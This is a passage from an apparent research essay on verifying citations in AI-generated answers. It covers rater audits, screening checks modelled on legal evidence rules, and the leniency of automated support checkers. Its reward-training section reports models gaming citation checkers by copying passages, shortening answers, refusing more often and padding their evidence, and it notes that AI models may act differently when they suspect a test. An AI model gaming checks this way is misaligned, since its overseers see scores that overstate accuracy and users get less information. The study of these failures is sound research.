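The share of planted errors also affects the result. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on checking identity cards, people were more lenient when fakes were rare, although their ability to tell fake cards from real ones stayed about the same. An audit with more errors than ordinary work would therefore make raters look stricter than they usually are. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* likewise warns that the proportion of true and false headlines may change the game's measured effect.

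Raters who suspect a test may check more carefully than usual. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for wrong figures in drafts and checked more lines when the researchers told it that errors were more common. It caught 32% of the errors with one check and all of them with nine. Pistillo and colleagues note that people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test, so audits probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch in practice.

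*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) is the closest recent equivalent with human participants. Twelve people with teaching experience reviewed an AI judge's scores for teaching videos. The researchers had changed some of the scores to be at least two points too high or too low on a five-point scale. They told the reviewers that the AI could be wrong, but not that some errors had been planted.

The reviewers caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. Their d′ was therefore about 1.1, the same as the raters' before training in the invented example, but their leniency was 0.72, closer to the raters' after training. Even when reviewers disagreed with the AI, they rarely changed their own scores.

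The reference scores were less certain than the answers in a factual test. Before seeing the AI's scores, the reviewers agreed only moderately (0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A researcher who had also seen the AI's comments settled the reference scores. Dong and colleagues dropped eight planted errors because the reviewers reached no clear consensus or the error required outside knowledge, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

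Agreement would not have guaranteed a correct key either. One video on cell division wrongly placed DNA copying in prophase I, a stage that begins after the copying is done. All 12 reviewers accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI judge caught the mistake.

Dong and colleagues report the reviewers' mistakes only for the group as a whole. A single reviewer's score on the 26 planted errors would have had a margin of error of about 19 points. They tested judgments of teaching quality, not of cited answers, and did not compare an agent before and after training. AI companies have started to test their automated monitors with planted flaws, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

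## Screening evidence before it is rated

A developer can check the evidence in answers against fixed criteria before lay raters see it, and so catch some of the errors the raters would miss. A judge screens expert testimony in much the same way.

### Five checks and their legal counterparts

A screen for cited answers could ask five questions, roughly in order of cost:

1. Does the source exist?
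2. Is the quotation exact, and does it mean the same thing in context?
3. Does the passage establish the claim?
4. Is the source reliable on this subject?
5. Does a search for contrary evidence change the picture?

| Check | Closest legal rule | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A party must show that a document is what the party says it is | A court can demand the original and punish a lawyer who invents a case |
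| Exactness and context | If a party quotes part of a document, the opponent can require the rest | No opponent asks, so the software has to fetch the rest |
| Support | *Daubert*'s requirement of fit, and the "analytical gap" in *Joiner* | An expert can combine several studies, but most software compares one claim with one passage |
| Reliability | *Daubert*'s questions about testing, error rates, standards and peer review | A judge can hear the expert explain the method, but a web page may not describe one |
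| Contrary evidence | None at the admission stage, because the opposing side presents it to the jury | The developer has to supply the opposition |

Checking whether a cited work exists mostly means looking it up. *CiteAudit* (2026) describes a manual check in which researchers searched scholarly databases and publishers' websites, then compared the title, authors, venue, year and identifiers with the citation. But an empty search doesn't prove that a work is invented. When the search tool behind Naboulsi's AI judge became less reliable, the judge failed to confirm real works.

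Exact quotation is even easier to ensure, because software can compare each quote with the source character by character or restrict the agent to copying text from the source. Menick and colleagues report that GopherCite's underlying model, after fine-tuning, quoted perfectly about 75% of the time without this constraint, so the constraint removed a source of error. Checking a quote's context takes more work, because a person or a model has to read the rest of the page.

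Reliability is the hardest criterion to carry over from court. A developer could borrow the black-box test from forensic science by having specialists check a sample of a website's claims on one subject and recording the error rate. That rate would apply only to that subject, because a company's website may be an excellent source on its own slogans but a poor one on the effects of its drinks.

The developer must also decide what to do when a check is inconclusive. A screen that copied Rule 702's burden of proof would reject any answer whose support it could not confirm, including truths that nobody has written down, such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher". *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, avoids this by having its checker judge separately whether the cited source supports the claim and whether all the available evidence does. This lets a developer penalise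 a bad citation without treating the claim as false. A page that fails to load counts as missing material, not as a contradiction.

### Three bad answers

The table shows how the checks would handle GopherCite's Red Bull answer, a finding that other researchers failed to replicate, and an invented reference.

| Check | Red Bull gives you "wings" | Failed replication | Invented reference |
|---|---|---|---|
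| Existence | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| Exactness and context | Passes if the quotation includes the word "slogan" | Passes | Nothing to check |
| Support | Caught if the checker reads the claim literally | Passes | Nothing to check |
| Reliability | Depends on whether the subject is slogans or drinks | Probably passes | Nothing to check |
| Contrary evidence | May find no page that bothers to deny it | Caught if the search finds the later studies | May still show whether the claim is true |

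Only the search for contrary evidence is likely to catch the failed replication. In *Joiner*'s terms, there is no gap between the data and the opinion, because the answer reports the study's finding accurately. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of software that checks claims only against their cited sources, since a source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

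An invented reference can pass screening if it resembles a real one. Naboulsi counted a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the citation still pointed to the intended work, and as a fabrication if it pointed to a different one. A checker that accepts the closest match in a database would not distinguish errors from fabrications.

### How well software checks support

Checking whether a source supports the claim is the most important step to automate, because many citations pass the easier checks and fail this one. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested research reports written by 14 models. Among the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases.

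More searching made support worse in the two models examined further. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the supported share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The absolute figures may be too low because the software assigned a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it and counted uncertain cases as failures. Newer versions have since replaced both models.

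An AI judge decided which citations were supported, so the figures also depend on that judge. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on identical answers and found that the share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%. They also tested the checkers on 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages. The last two columns below show discrimination and leniency, calculated from the published results.

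| Checker | Accepted supporting passages | Accepted other passages | Discrimination (d′) | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 90% | 46% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 8% | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 8% | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| RAGAS | 30% | 4% | 1.2 | −1.1 |
| DeBERTa | 25% | 3% | 1.2 | −1.3 |

The checkers are about equally good at telling supporting passages from others, and differ mainly in leniency. A developer could therefore make an agent's citations look several times better by switching to a more lenient checker. But strict checkers also reject good citations, and four of the five rejected at least half of them. The checkers also disagreed about which citations to reject. Agreement among three of them was only 0.27 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect.

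Goo and colleagues propose setting the threshold from human labels. The developer collects citations that people have judged unsupported, has the checker score them, and sorts the scores. With 99 such citations and a target of catching 90%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score, and the screen flags anything at or below it. A new unsupported citation's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the old scores, so the citation has at least a 90% chance of being flagged. The guarantee limits how many unsupported citations the screen misses, but not how many good ones it flags by mistake. It also assumes that new errors resemble the old ones, which is unlikely to stay true if the developer trains an agent to pass the check.

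Human labels are not perfectly consistent either. In *Understanding before verifying* (2026), three information science specialists classified citations by accuracy, and their agreement was about 0.75, where 0 is chance. In *VetScore* (2026), veterinary experts judged whether sources supported claims, and their agreement was 0.62. When experts disagree this often, a checker cannot match all of them, and scoring it against one expert's labels will understate how good it is.

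Huang and colleagues built a checker that also covers contrary evidence. It uses the whole report to interpret a claim, searches the wider literature, and generates follow-up questions about each document. On their benchmark, it was 14.3 percentage points more accurate than a general research agent used as a checker, and 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE, an older tool that matches claims with search snippets.

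### When the check becomes the reward

A developer who already has a checker may want to use its score in training, but this can make answers less informative. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5-9B with a reward equal to the share of sentences in its answer that a checker found to be supported by the retrieved passages. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 on a set of ambiguous factual questions. But the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of text copied from the passages rose from 39% to 73%. The score for including the expected answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6. Some of that fall probably reflects omissions rather than false answers, but users would still have learned less.

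Penalties only led the model to a different shortcut. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model kept the rate of copying near its original level, but refusals rose from 6% to 15% of questions. With a penalty for copying, the model refused 65% of questions, and two-thirds of its sentences added nothing to what was in the question.

Pham and colleagues had more success when they gave credit only to supported sentences that the model wrote in its own words and that added something to the question. They also compared each sentence with the others, so that a copied sentence could not benefit from being in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, this typically cut the error rate in the models' own sentences by 38%, and the score for expected answers stayed within one point of the original. The model also refused less often when the passages did not contain the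 answer, which is a drawback.

A model can satisfy a support check by padding its evidence as well as by copying. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied padding in a small artificial task where they could calculate the truth exactly. A program allowed or blocked an action based on ten facts, such as the user's role, and a model had to name the facts that decided the outcome. One checker tested only whether the named facts were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. After training on this checker, the checker's score was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation listed eight facts when three were enough. Training on the true score instead raised that score to 0.871.

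The problem was predictable before training. On prepared examples, the lenient checker rated the worse of two explanations higher 21% of the time, and its scores were too high on average. The damage appeared in all ten repeat runs, although its size varied. A developer could test a citation checker the same way before using it in training, with pairs of answers in which one is precise and the other padded.

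Better checkers reduce gaming but don't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak checker, which agreed with a panel of stronger models 76–82% of the time, with one that agreed 92% of the time. Even with the better checker, the panel found that the trained model did not meet a substantial share of the criteria it had seemingly learned to satisfy. Some developers also guard against particular tricks. For example, *Thomson* (2026) looks up each citation in a database and lowers the citation reward when an agent keeps citing the same easy source.

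Two training experiments had better results because the reward did not depend only on evidence the agent had chosen. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), an answer earned one point if a model found no contradiction between it and a set of web documents, and nothing otherwise. In long answers, the share of false claims fell by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims hardly changed. The trained model also gave fewer wrong answers to short factual questions, partly because it learned to say "I don't know". However, a claim that no document discusses can still earn the full reward.

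*Chaining the Evidence* gave credit for citations only when the final answer was correct. A 30-billion-parameter agent trained this way scored 24.8% on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, compared with 18.9% when only correctness was rewarded. When a 4-billion-parameter agent also received citation credit for wrong answers, its accuracy fell to 13.3%, below the 14.1% it had scored before reinforcement learning. If most attempts at a question fail, a wrong answer with good citations can score above average, and training then reinforces it.

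| Experiment | What earned the reward | Change in the check's score | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Sentences supported by the passages | 87.1 → 98.9 | 45.5 → 27.6 |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Naming enough facts to settle the decision | Reached 0.940 | 0.731 → 0.667 |
| Chen and colleagues | No contradiction with web documents | Not comparable | 39.3% fewer false claims in long answers |
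| *Chaining the Evidence*, 30B | Correct answers, with extra credit for citations | 4.0 → 5.2 of about 10 criteria met | 18.9% → 24.8% |

The last row compares two trained agents, and the other rows compare a model before and after training. Shao and colleagues also raised their agent's average score across four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, using a reward that included a citation check. Those benchmarks grade reports against rubrics, and the reward had several other parts, so the gain doesn't show how the citation check affected accuracy.

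### Changing the judge instead

A developer could try to improve how evidence is judged by using expert raters instead of screening it, but expertise alone may not be enough. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims from research reports in their own fields. They included hidden test claims, four altered for every genuine one, and told the specialists that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. If any rejection of an altered claim counted as correct, they must have accepted between 24% and 49% of the altered claims.

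The specialists did much better as auditors, reviewing disagreements between the existing verdict and a checker's, with reasons for both. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds, and they then accepted at most 11% of the altered claims. But the checkers also improved from round to round, so specialists who just deferred to them would have improved too.

Another option is to collect feedback after the outcome is known. A person who asks which battery fits a camera can rate the answer after trying the battery. A confident false answer might win approval at first but would lose it when the battery didn't fit. This addresses the cause of the problem that Lang and colleagues described, because the rater learns something about the world that the agent did not choose to show.

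Many answers can't be tested this way. Advice about diet may take decades to prove right or wrong, and whether a patient recovers doesn't always show whether the advice was good. Some claims, such as the slogan that Red Bull gives you wings, have no consequences to check because nobody acts on them. A developer could have another model simulate the consequences, but unless the simulation used information from outside the answer, it would only repeat the agent's claim as a prediction.

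Developers can also train agents to write answers that are easy to verify. GopherCite used short quotations for this reason, since raters can judge a sentence faster than a web page. But an agent that makes every answer look easy to verify may just become more persuasive. *Chaining the Evidence* reduces this risk with a reward that first requires a correct answer, then gives credit for naming each intermediate step, citing a page that supports it, and connecting the steps to the answer. This reward requires questions with known answers. To learn whether the training helps on other questions, developers would have to measure whether raters reject more wrong answers, not just whether they approve right ones faster.

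### Whether raters stop checking

Screening could make raters less careful, just as jurors may take a judge's decision to admit evidence as a sign that it is sound. Suppose raters see 1,000 citations, 600 of which support their claims, and approve 80% of those and 40% of the rest. Of the citations they approve, 75% are good. A screen with AttrScore's error rates would pass 540 good citations and 184 bad ones. If the raters stayed as careful as before, 85% of the citations they approved would be good. If they approved everything that passed, about 75% would be good, the same as without the screen.

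With GPT-4o's error rates, the screen would pass only 276 good citations and 32 bad ones. Even if raters then approved everything, 90% of the approved citations would be good, but the screen would have discarded more than half of the good ones. Both examples assume that the screen and the raters make unrelated mistakes. If the same convincing quotations fool both, screening helps less.

Raters may become more lenient even if nobody tells them about the screen, because a good screen makes bad citations rare, as fakes were in the identity-card experiment. Hiding the screen's verdict would therefore remove only part of the risk. Planting errors that pass the screen would keep some bad citations among those the raters check and show how many they miss.

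Developers could also show raters the checker's reasons instead of a label such as "verified", so that raters have something to examine. To test whether this keeps raters careful, researchers could give three groups the same screened answers with planted errors, telling one group nothing about the check, showing another the label, and showing the third the reasons. The results would also show whether the label itself persuades raters.
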